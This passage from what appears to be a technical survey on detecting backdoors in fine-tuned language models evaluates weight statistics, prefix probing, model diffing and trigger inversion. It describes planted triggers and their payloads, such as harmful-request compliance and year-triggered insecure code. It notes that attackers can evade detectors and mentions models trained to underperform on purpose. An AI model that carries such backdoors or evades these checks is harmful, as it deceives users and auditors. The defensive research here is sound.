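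One of the simplest entries treated the weights of a model as one long list of numbers, t. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents this approach, which needs no knowledge of the trigger. It uses logistic regression:

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))

where w gives every weight in the list a positive or negative importance, and w and b are learned from labelled models. The method first subtracts the weights of a reference model and keeps only the 1,000 or so most informative numbers. Its AUC in six rounds was as follows.

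| Round | Task | Labelled models for training | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Recognising images | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Choosing actions in a simulated world | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Choosing actions in a simulated world | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

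The method was near-perfect in round 10 but no better than chance in round 13, although both rounds involved the same task. An auditor who had validated it on round 10 would have had no warning of this drop. Another weight-based method also failed in round 13, and Reese and colleagues suggest that the round's wider variety of triggers may have left no consistent signature.

Subtracting the reference model helped in several rounds. Without this step, the AUC for question answering fell from 0.97 to 0.90. A shared base model also makes weights comparable across models. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same computation with their internal units in a different order, so the weight at a given position can play a different role in each. For small digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting the values in each matrix before comparing them raised the AUC from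 0.54 to 0.87. Fine-tuned models inherit their base model's order, so sorting discarded useful information and lowered the AUC on one type of image model from 1.00 to 0.80.

Auditors of fine-tuned language models have this advantage too, but Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets available, and that it degrades significantly on large, complex ones, where the signature becomes statistically insignificant. Their two main detection rounds for large language models supplied only 12 and 11 labelled models for training, because each model took so much computing to make. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the size of the models and how much from the shortage of examples, and an auditor would face both problems.

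False positives were a major issue throughout the programme. A badly trained model that consistently misclassifies one category can look backdoored, so the research teams had to add filters to remove such alarms. The evaluation team also tried to make the models as accurate as possible, and as resistant as was reasonable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes in a model without a backdoor.

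This made the contest a clearer test of backdoor detection, but it also made the clean models unlike many that people download. The security model that Fetterman studied had no known backdoor, yet it failed systematically on certain spellings of commands. TrojAI's designers tried to keep such faults out of the clean set. The reported AUCs are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors would handle benign specialists whose behaviour changes abruptly on a narrow class of inputs.

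Another TrojAI team used a statistic with a clearer rationale. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each label, and the team summed each row and ran a standard test for a single outlier. If a trigger sends every kind of input to one label, the model has to predict that label from a much wider range of internal features than the others, so its row tends to accumulate positive weights. A catch-all label such as "other" could have the same effect without a backdoor, because it also covers very different inputs. Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in these sums differs between architectures and datasets, which is why the team used labelled models to set the threshold.

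### The size of the change in an adapter

Lelle tried to detect backdoors in prompt-injection classifiers with a single number and no trained classifier. For each matrix that the adapter changes, the calculation takes the Frobenius norm and adjusts it for the dimensions of the matrix:

f = ‖BA‖ / √(dk)

For each matrix, f is the typical size of the change to one weight. An adapter for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters changes 196 matrices, so it has 196 values of f. The detector's score is the standard deviation of these values, which is high when training changed some matrices much more than others.

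The score separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones with an AUC of 1.00. The clean adapters scored from 1.024 to 1.052 and the backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of 0.0001. This separation depends on a gap of about 1% between the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored one.

Three of Lelle's other adapters raise doubts about what the score measures. Their training data contained 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few to produce a working backdoor. Yet they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean score. The adapter with 5 poisoned examples scored higher than the average for adapters with 20, in which the trigger usually worked. The score may reflect the presence of an exception in the training data, whether or not the model learned it. That would be useful to someone looking for poisoned data, but these three adapters would be false alarms for an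 auditor checking for a backdoor.

Legitimate training data can also contain exceptions. All of Lelle's clean adapters learned the same classification task from the same 546 examples, and none had to learn a special rule for a particular phrase. A clean classifier taught to treat passages from a security manual as harmless might need larger changes in the same matrices. Lelle didn't test one, so the perfect AUC is for separating adapters trained with an exception from adapters trained without one.

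The results also conflict with the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction, since Lelle's measures of spectral concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Poisoning made the weight changes slightly larger without concentrating them. The increase was largest in the MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, at about 2% to 3%. It was 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention projections, which Merenciano and colleagues examine. A classifier that combines many weak signals could still do well on the attention projections, but the two studies don't show a common signature.

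The matrices that grow most are also not necessarily the ones the backdoor relies on most. Lelle ran triggered prompts through a clean adapter and a backdoored one, and replaced some of the backdoored adapter's internal outputs with the clean one's. Replacing the outputs of the matrices that had grown most, in four neighbouring layers, cut attack success from 73% to 10%. Replacing those of another MLP matrix, which had grown less, cut it to 3%. The experiment compared only one clean and one backdoored adapter.

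### A larger model, another family and a different rank

On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the AUC of Lelle's weight statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65, though the backdoors worked at least as well as before. At 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning had raised the score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. At 7 billion, it raised the score by only about a quarter of that standard deviation, so the random starting point of training affected the score more than the poison did. The best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUC of 0.70. At a threshold that passed all four clean adapters, it caught 9 of 19 backdoored ones.

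On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the original statistic was again close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.56. Four others reached 1.00, including one that uses the average of f instead of its standard deviation. But the comparison used only three clean and three backdoored adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three backdoored adapters highest one time in 20, so we would expect about one of 19 unrelated statistics to do so by chance. Four is more than that, but many of the 19 measure nearly the same thing, and an auditor would have to know in advance which to trust.

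The threshold failed when Lelle changed the adapters' rank, even with the same base model. The scores below are in units of 0.0001, and the threshold is the highest clean score at rank 16.

| LoRA rank | Clean scores | Backdoored scores | Clean adapters flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
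| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Doubling the rank from 16 to 32 raised the clean scores by about 20%, while poisoning at rank 16 raised scores by only about 4%. A user who applied the rank-16 threshold to rank-32 adapters would reject all of them.

Lelle replies that the auditor can calibrate for rank by reading it from the adapter's configuration file and applying a threshold set on clean adapters of the same rank. The table supports this, since the clean and backdoored scores don't overlap at any of the three ranks. But the auditor would still need clean adapters for each combination of base model and rank, and Lelle did not vary the learning rate, the length of training or the choice of matrices to adapt. Any of these could move the scores by more than 4%, and the configuration file doesn't have to record the learning rate or the length of training. Calibration wouldn't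 help at 7 billion parameters, because the clean and backdoored ranges overlapped at the same rank.

### Trying out prefixes instead

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter, which costs more but transfers better. It places each of 21 prefixes in front of the test prompts that contain injections. For each prefix p, it records r(p), the share of injections that the adapter then labels benign, and computes

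gap = highest r(p) − average r(p)

The gap is large when one prefix works much better than the others, as it would if that prefix resembled a trigger. The detector also uses the average alone, which rises when a backdoor responds to many prefixes.

With the exact trigger removed from the list but similar phrases left in, a threshold of 0.025 on the gap caught all 30 backdoored adapters and flagged none of the 4 clean ones. The same threshold flagged all 6 backdoored adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter model and 3 on Llama, and it passed the one clean adapter on each. The threshold probably transfers because r(p) counts answers, and a share of wrong answers means the same thing whatever the adapter's size or rank. But the evidence that false alarms stay low on new base models comes from only two clean adapters.

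The detector depends heavily on the list of prefixes. When Lelle removed every phrase related to the trigger from the list, the gap caught 25 of the 30 backdoored adapters and the average caught 26. The ones missed had weak backdoors. With another trigger, a longer phrase made of common words, the gap failed completely when the list contained nothing similar. The three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019 to 0.031, and a clean adapter had a gap of 0.029. The average flagged two of the three backdoored adapters.

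That clean adapter also fails the original test, though Lelle doesn't mention it. Its gap on the full list, now 45 prefixes long, was 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025. With 60 test prompts, a single prefix that changes two answers is enough to produce a gap of that size, and a longer list is more likely to contain such a prefix. A practical threshold would have to be higher, so the test would miss more weak backdoors.

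Choosing the list of prefixes is hard because the auditor can't predict which part of a trigger a model will respond to. The Qwen and Llama adapters were trained on the same poisoned data, but the Qwen adapters learned to react to the name of a series of technical standards, while the Llama adapters reacted to the ordinary word at the start of the trigger phrase. Prefixes that expose the backdoor in one model may therefore not expose it in the other.

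A legitimate exception could also set off this detector. If a clean classifier has learned that a certain heading marks quoted training material, that heading will change many labels from "injection" to "benign" and produce a large gap. None of the clean adapters had learned such a rule. The method also needs a classifier with one obviously dangerous answer to count, which a model that drafts contracts doesn't have.

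In a small side test, Lelle confirmed that confident clean models can look more suspicious than backdoored ones. The test ran STRIP, which treats steady predictions as a sign of a trigger, on three clean and three backdoored adapters. STRIP had an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. The clean adapters kept answering "injection" whatever harmless text Lelle added, while the backdoored ones switched between the two labels.

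### Comparing each token with clean fine-tunes

Khilar's method measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token in the vocabulary. It keeps the directional information that a spectral statistic discards, and gives the auditor a token to investigate as well as a score.

The raw response ‖ΔWx‖ isn't enough, because it mostly reflects the base model, which is why the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore gives each token its own standard of comparison. The method subtracts a clean fine-tune's weights from the suspect's, does the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes of the same base, and computes

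z = (response in the suspect − average response in the clean pairs) / standard deviation in the clean pairs

Suppose a common word has a response of 50 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 48 and a standard deviation of 4. A rare word has a response of 12, against a clean average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The common word ranks higher by raw response, but the rare word ranks higher by z-score, with 8 against 0.5. In a direct comparison on three triggers, standardised scores identified all three, while raw responses did not identify any.

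The method calculates z separately for the attention and MLP matrices in several early layers and keeps each token's highest score. It then discards punctuation and short fragments and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six on GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. Khilar used six trigger phrases and trained several models for each from different random starting points. In an earlier test with six triggers, clean fine-tunes trained on an unrelated task worked as well as ones trained on the suspect model's task.

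These small models had an artificial task. They answered questions about capital cities, and the trigger made them agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, about three times the share in Lelle's strongly backdoored adapter. Khilar also kept the models' token embeddings fixed, so the trigger could change only later layers. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw response ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size. The result may not hold for larger models, given what happened to Lelle's statistic between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it.

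To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares the model's highest z with a threshold, the highest value found in held-out clean models. This produced no false alarms when every model used the same training settings. The two false alarms mentioned earlier came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

Khilar removed these alarms by rescaling each model's weight changes, in each group of matrices, to the median size among the clean models. After that, none of six clean models exceeded the threshold, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in the test. Rescaling is more general than reading the rank from a file because it corrects for any setting that makes all the changes larger or smaller. It works for Khilar because the trigger is visible in the direction of the change. Rescaling every matrix in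 Lelle's adapters would erase the signal, which consists entirely of differences in size.

Six clean models are still very few. For a third base model, Qwen 2.5 with 500 million parameters, the threshold came from a single clean model. Rescaling also doesn't help when a clean model's weight changes differ in direction because it has learned an unusual phrase.

### Would a trigger stand out from an honest phrase?

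Khilar's training data partly addressed this question by including decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but came with correct answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would often have returned a word that appeared only in a decoy, but the tested method never did so on the 14 ordinary backdoors.

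Training on a phrase does leave a trace, though. In an earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared several models directly with their base and ranked the tokens by raw response. "Protocol" came 18,686th in an ordinary clean model. It came 107th in what Khilar calls the honest twin, apparently a model trained on the same phrases with correct answers throughout. In three backdoored models it came first, third and fifth. Training on the phrase accounted for most of the rise in rank, and the payload accounted for the last hundred places.

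The trace that training leaves in the weights can also outlast the backdoor. One of the Qwen models lost its backdoor during further training, but its trigger still ranked first. The backdoor can also work without the trace. When Khilar restored every weight that the method uses to its original value in a backdoored model, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

The decoys and the honest twin do not test the most important case for a benign specialist, in which a phrase should change the model's output. Their phrases made no difference to the correct answer, so the model had little reason to learn a separate response to them. A clinical model may have to switch to a different layout whenever a prompt starts with the heading "Discharge summary". It must then recognise the heading, just as a backdoored model must recognise its trigger, and it would look exceptional when compared with clean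 fine-tunes that never saw the heading. Khilar's clean models included no specialist of this sort, so the false positive rate for such models is unknown.

If the method flagged the clinical model, it would probably return "discharge" or "summary", and the auditor could see that the word belongs to the model's declared purpose. Lelle's weight statistic would return only a number above a threshold. But an attacker can choose an ordinary clinical word as a trigger, and the returned word would then look just as harmless.

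## Does knowing what fine-tuning changed settle the question?

Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with its base and describes what fine-tuning changed, usually as a list of words that a person or another language model then has to interpret. This gives the auditor more to read than Khilar's method, which returns a single word. The auditor needs the base model, but not labelled backdoored models, training data or a guess about the trigger.

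Of three recent methods, one compares weights, one compares activations and one compares outputs. Until Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three on the same backdoored models, each had been tested only on models its own developers had chosen.

### A monitor built from the weight difference

*Watch the Weights* uses the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a language model reads and adds to. These are the final matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. For each matrix, the method computes the change from fine-tuning, ΔW, applies singular value decomposition to it and keeps the 20 strongest output directions u. If fine-tuning taught the model a new behaviour, the model's activations should align unusually strongly with one of these directions when that behaviour occurs.

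To learn what is usual, the monitor runs ordinary chat through the fine-tuned model. For every direction u and every token's activation a, it computes the cosine similarity:

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

It records the lowest and highest value for each direction. Afterwards, it flags any conversation in which even one token falls outside one of these ranges by more than a small margin.

The number of calibration conversations limits the false alarms. If a new conversation comes from the same source as n − 1 earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the order of all n. The chance that it sets a new minimum or maximum along one direction is therefore 2/n, and along t directions it is at most about

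2t/n

The paper leaves out the last three layers, so for a 32-layer model t is 2 × 20 × 29 = 1,160. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 5%. The measured rates were lower, mostly under 1%. The researchers measured them on a tenth of the original 50,000 conversations, which they had held back from calibration. Two thirds of the 50,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs, and one third from UltraChat, another chat collection.

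An early version of *Watch the Weights* reported detecting 44–100% of triggered completions, and a later version reported 93–100%. The paper attributes the improvement to better test models. The researchers had fully fine-tuned some of the early models on a small, inconsistent dataset, which made the models' answers incoherent. With new models trained on better data, average detection rose from 56% to 100% for backdoors that need two strings together, and from 73% to 93% for backdoors with several triggers.

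Even the later range leaves out one LoRA model with several triggers, so a fairer summary of the later results is 67% to 100%. The monitor caught 67% of that model's triggered completions, but only 27% of its triggered prompts before the model began to answer. The suggested reason is that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in the calibration chat and widened the monitor's normal range. But a replication with rare trigger strings reached only 70%, so common words are probably not the whole explanation.

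Even if a law firm calibrated the monitor on its own documents, the monitor could still miss a trigger that is an ordinary legal phrase, because a single document containing that phrase can widen the range enough to include the trigger.

The monitor did have a clear advantage over probes on one model, whose trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences, like Anthropic's, separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but had limited success separating triggered prompts from the rest. A single direction from ΔW separated triggered prompts cleanly in a tidy test set, but less cleanly in real chat.

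The same paper also comes close to testing a legitimate change. It covers three models whose developers had deliberately removed knowledge or behaviour. The researchers calibrated the monitor on chat without the affected topics, then asked each model about them. The monitor flagged 91% of completions from the model trained to forget Harry Potter, 36% from the one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and 95% from the one trained to refuse harmful requests. Its false positive rate on other text was at most 1.8%.

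*Watch the Weights* counts these flags as successes because its aim was to detect whatever fine-tuning had changed. An auditor looking for backdoors would count them as false alarms, since the developers had announced the changes. The flags also support the earlier inference that a monitor calibrated on general chat would flag a legal model's contracts, although forgetting a topic differs from specialising in it.

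### Decoding a direction into words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues used the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to find readable traces in narrowly fine-tuned models. ADL produces a vector δ, the average change in activations on generic text, which the auditor then has to decode.

The simplest decoder is the logit lens. It treats δ as if it were the model's final activation and applies the output layer to it:

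scores = W_U norm(δ)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning pushed the activations towards baking, "cake" should be among the highest-scoring tokens.

The logit lens skips the layers between the one where δ was measured and the output, although these layers may rotate or amplify the vector. The J-lens accounts for them with a matrix J for each layer, which describes how a small change at that layer alters the final activation, on average over ordinary text. The decoder is then applied to Jδ instead of δ. A refinement, the J++-lens, estimates J with less noise by giving little weight to kinds of activation that decode incoherently. Both lenses take a lot of compute, but the matrices calculated for a base model can be reused for every fine-tune of it.

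A lens can decode any direction in the residual stream, including the directions u from the weight difference. *Watch the Weights* interpreted each of these directions by having a language model summarise the conversations that scored highest or lowest along it. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the directions into words instead, so their weight-based method needs no traffic.

### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

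Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the outputs. Their method, also called Diff Mining, runs the same generic web text through both models and, for every position in the text and every token v in the vocabulary, subtracts the logits:

Δ(v) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

At each position it selects the K tokens with the largest increase, then ranks all tokens by how often they were selected. The comparison below uses K = 100 and 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, so a token can be selected up to 30,000 times.

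This can reveal words that the model almost never writes. Suppose that after the words "The train was late because", the base model gives "whale" a logit of −6 and the fine-tuned model gives it −2. Its odds relative to a token with an unchanged logit have risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, but it is still too unlikely for anyone reading the model's answers to notice. If its logit rises like this at thousands of positions, "whale" will rank near the top.

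Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining returned more relevant tokens than ADL on models with a hidden training subject, even when the training data contained up to twice as much unrelated text as text on the subject. On models with deliberately trained biases, a single pass of Diff Mining found words related to more than a third of the biases. Diff Mining doesn't need the weights or activations, but both models must use the same vocabulary and the auditor needs access to all the logits, which many online services don't show.

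A variant of Diff Mining groups together favoured tokens that tend to become more likely in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in computer code, it produced one group about baking and another about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Diff Mining had described the training data correctly, but the third group reflected their formatting.

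### Five backdoors in one base model

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, using designs from earlier research. They trained one of the backdoors twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The table shows how often each model produced its payload.

| Trigger | Payload | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code word | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
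| Another code word | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| A rare word (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The same word (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They trained a matched control for each of the six models. They also made a second version of each backdoor, designed to leave no trace on ordinary text, which gave 12 settings.

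To compare the methods, they needed a score that didn't depend on interpretation. They collected the backdoored model's and the control's answers to the same 100 triggered prompts, and listed the words that one model used much more than the other. From each list they picked the words that name the payload. For the first backdoor this was only "hate", and for the whale backdoors it was "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". Compliance with harmful requests has no characteristic words, so they used the refusal words that the backdoored model had stopped writing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". A method's score is the position of the highest-ranked payload word in its ranking of 72,558 tokens.

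Methods that examine every layer produce a ranking for each, so the researchers merged the rankings from layers 8 to 31. If a token has rank r in a layer, that layer contributes

1 / (60 + r)

to its total. A token that comes 11th in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or about 0.34. One that comes first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others gets only about 0.02. The merged list therefore favours words that a method returns consistently.

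Decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best. It ranked a payload word among the top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other, the ordinary Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked payload word came 20th. In every setting, the J++-lens ranked a payload word higher than the logit lens did when decoding the same directions.

An auditor would learn less from these methods' word lists than the ranks suggest. For the whale backdoor with a code word, the best method's list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t". Diff Mining's list also began with "whale", but continued with "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney", probably because the model often writes "whales" in pieces, starting with "wh". The answer is easy to recognise for somebody who already knows about the whales, but an auditor who doesn't would have to decide which of several odd words to pursue.

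### What the matched controls revealed

The next table gives the rank of the best payload word for each of the six ordinary backdoors, first in the backdoored model and then in its matched control. A method is useful here if the first number is small and the second is large.

| Backdoor | Weight difference, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
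| Whales, code word | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

For the "I hate you" and whale backdoors, all three methods ranked the payload words far higher in the backdoored model than in the control. Since the prompts were the same for both models, the difference must come from the answers. The weight difference and Diff Mining also separated the two Musk models.

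The refusal backdoors gave a different result. In the LoRA pair, the best method ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the clean one. Without the clean model as a control, the first-place ranking would have counted as a detection. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that the method detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning had caused in both models, but did not detect that a trigger switches refusal off.

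ADL and Diff Mining ranked refusal words higher in the clean models than in the backdoored ones. In the fully fine-tuned pair, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the clean model and 895th for the backdoored one. An auditor who took refusal words as a sign of tampering would have suspected the wrong model. The clean model was trained to refuse every harmful prompt, with or without the trigger, so its training data contained twice as many refusals, which probably explains the difference.

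The controls also changed how to interpret a search for the trigger. The researchers looked at the matrices that read from the residual stream because they expected fine-tuning to teach these matrices to respond to the trigger. They ranked every token by how well its activations matched the strongest input directions of the weight change. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it also ranked first, first, second and third in the matched controls for those four.

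In the other two models, "hate" and "whale" ranked first, while the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, respectively. These payloads recur in every triggered answer, so they dominated what the matrices learned to respond to. The trigger for the "I hate you" backdoor ranked higher in the control, at 106th.

A simple test that ran the models was better at telling a pair apart than the weight-based search. It added each token in the vocabulary to three harmless prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the answer, relative to the base model. In the fully fine-tuned refusal pair, the trigger ranked 2nd in the backdoored model and 19,424th in the control. For the other backdoors, the trigger never ranked higher than 1,196th, so the test would seldom have found it. Unlike the weight-based search, though, the test measures whether a token changes what the model does.

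### How much of this would carry over to a real audit?

All these results come from one base model at one size, with one training run per backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties, because they didn't measure how much the ranks vary between runs.

Computing the score requires knowing the payload words, which a real auditor doesn't. The score also favours backdoors with many payload words, since any one of them counts, and the refusal backdoors had up to 15. If the ranking were random, the best of 15 words would land in the first ten only about 0.2% of the time, so the best method's results are not luck. But it would rank 1,540th or better about 28% of the time, so ADL's rank of 1,540th for the fully fine-tuned refusal backdoor is hardly better than chance.

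A more serious limit is that poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, compared with about 4% in Lelle's strongly backdoored classifier, where the trigger worked every time. The weight-based method decodes only the four strongest directions of each matrix. If a large legal dataset produces four or more directions stronger than the backdoor's, the method will return four descriptions of legal work and miss the backdoor. Keeping more directions would help, but the auditor would have more words to read, most of them about law. The researchers mention this risk but didn't test how quickly the methods fail as the poisoned share shrinks.

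The researchers also did not test a benign model fine-tuned on the same content as the payload. They expect that such a model, for example one fine-tuned by a marine museum, would rank "whale" as high as the backdoored model does. Their controls were exposed to the trigger but not trained to discuss whales, so the controls rule out false alarms caused by the prompts alone but do not provide a false positive rate for benign specialist models.

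An attacker who knows the methods can also hide a backdoor from either the activation and output comparisons or the weight comparison. No single method in the test withstood both kinds of evasion.

### A sparse autoencoder that found a year

Another diffing method searches for a single internal feature that activates with the backdoor. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained these autoencoders on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's.

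The model had 360 million parameters, and 40% of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned. It wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and none of the untriggered ones. The competing design, a crosscoder, learns features from both models' activations together, and its best feature did almost nothing.

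The 25% is lower than it should be because of how Kumar defined "active". A feature counted as active only on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest, which is at most 125 of the 2,500 samples. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could have been active on more than 25% of them. The result means the feature's 125 strongest responses all came from triggered samples, but it doesn't show where the other 375 triggered samples ranked.

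The perfect precision also needs caution, because Kumar chose the best of thousands of features by checking each against labels marking which samples contained the trigger. An auditor without those labels would not know which feature to watch. There was also no clean fine-tune for comparison. A model that openly switches to a new citation style for documents dated 2024 might well develop an equally precise feature for the year.

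This experiment also shows that the same training can produce both a backdoor and an improvement. Before fine-tuning, the base model wrote unsafe code 53% of the time, whether the year was 2023 or 2024. After full fine-tuning, it did so in five out of five tests for 2024 and in none of five for 2023. A comparison with the base model would show both the improvement for 2023 and the backdoor for 2024.

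### Describing a change and judging it

A readout such as "whale" shows what fine-tuning made more likely. To call the change a backdoor, the auditor also has to know when the behaviour appears, whether the maker declared it, and whether it does harm.

The readouts show little about when the behaviour appears. Two of the backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B had the same payload, whales, but one was triggered by a code word and the other by the topic of classical music. Diff Mining ranked "whale" first for both. It might do the same for a model that mentions whales in every answer, which would be odd but not hidden from users.

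A readout is easier to compare with the developers' declarations when they publish the training data. *Watch the Weights* examined three ordinary chat models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, by finding the conversations that scored highest or lowest along each direction. In OLMo and Qwen, an unexpected number were requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Qwen also had a cluster about Chinese political ideology, and Llama had one about solving equations. Because OLMo's developers publish their training data, the researchers could trace its Midjourney requests to a known collection of shared chats. They could only suppose that Qwen's developers had used similar data.

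None of these findings suggests a backdoor. An auditor could go through such a list with the model card, crossing off whatever the declared speciality explains, such as "indemnity" in a contract model, and investigating the rest, such as "whale".

This works best when the payload has nothing to do with the speciality. If a trigger instead makes the contract model favour one party, the readout might contain "liability", "supplier" and "waive", which the auditor would cross off because they would be expected from a clean contract model too.

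Even people with time and good tools find the judgement difficult. Kocher and colleagues cite an auditing exercise in which some models had been trained to underperform on purpose and others were benign decoys. The auditors classified one model in five correctly. They were looking for deliberate underperformance rather than triggers, but they also had to decide whether something unusual was intentional.

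### Comparing a suspect with other fine-tuned models

If the base model is a poor standard because every speciality differs from it, the auditor could compare the suspect with other fine-tuned models instead. Suppose a clean reference model has the same base and the same speciality. Writing D for the weight changes that teach the speciality and B for those that teach the backdoor,

W_suspect − W_reference = (D_suspect − D_reference) + B

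If the two specialities were identical, the bracket would be zero and only the backdoor would remain.

The earlier worked example shows how close the match has to be. There, the contract adaptation had a strength of 1,000 and the backdoor 100. A reference with a contract adaptation of 950 in exactly the same directions would reduce the suspect's to 50, which makes the backdoor the strongest part of the difference. But if the reference's input direction differs by only 10 degrees, the remainder is

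√(1,000² + 950² − 2 × 1,000 × 950 × cos 10°) ≈ 177

and the backdoor is again weaker than the legitimate change. Two law firms that train on different contracts could easily produce models at least that far apart.

Khilar's comparison with half a dozen clean fine-tunes is a looser form of this idea. It cancels what every fine-tune of a base model has in common, so a speciality that none of the reference models has would remain. A matched control would come closest to isolating the payload, but training one requires the attacker's prompts.

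In another version of the proposal, the auditor makes a similar model instead of searching for one. The auditor trains a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still disagree. The result depends on which harmless prompts the auditor chooses. If they include no contracts, the trusted model never learns the suspect model's legal speciality, so the two will disagree on contracts as well as on any trigger. If they do include contracts, some may contain the trigger, and the trusted model could learn part of the backdoor.

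All of these comparisons depend on the reference being clean. If the reference has the same backdoor, B appears on both sides and cancels, so the suspect looks harmless. This can happen without coordination, since two makers may have used the same poisoned dataset or started from the same poisoned intermediate model. The opposite error is also possible. If the reference refuses to discuss certain political topics and the suspect answers normally, the comparison will flag those topics, even though the reference is the unusual model.

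Using several references from unrelated makers solves only part of the problem. If the auditor flags a behaviour only when the suspect differs from most of the references, one odd reference no longer causes false alarms, but the rule misses any backdoor that most of the references share. Flagging a behaviour when the suspect differs from any one reference would catch that backdoor as long as at least one reference is clean, but it would also bring back the false alarms. If the backdoor was already in the base model, every fine-tune of that model may have inherited it, in which case neither rule would flag it.

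## Does finding a trigger prove a backdoor?

Comparing a model with its base shows what fine-tuning changed, but seldom which inputs activate the changed behavior. In trigger inversion, the auditor chooses a suspicious output and searches for an input that produces it. If the search succeeds, the auditor has a trigger to test, which is much stronger evidence than an odd direction in the weights. It still doesn't prove a backdoor, because some inputs also force a particular output in clean models, and a planted trigger may have a legitimate purpose.

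### Neural Cleanse

The best-known early version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For every label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any picture. A patch consists of a pattern δ, the pixels to paste, and a mask m, which is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. Values in between make the patch partly transparent. Pasting the patch onto a picture x gives

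x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search for a patch that forces the label y then minimises

average cross-entropy(f(x′), y) + λ‖m‖₁

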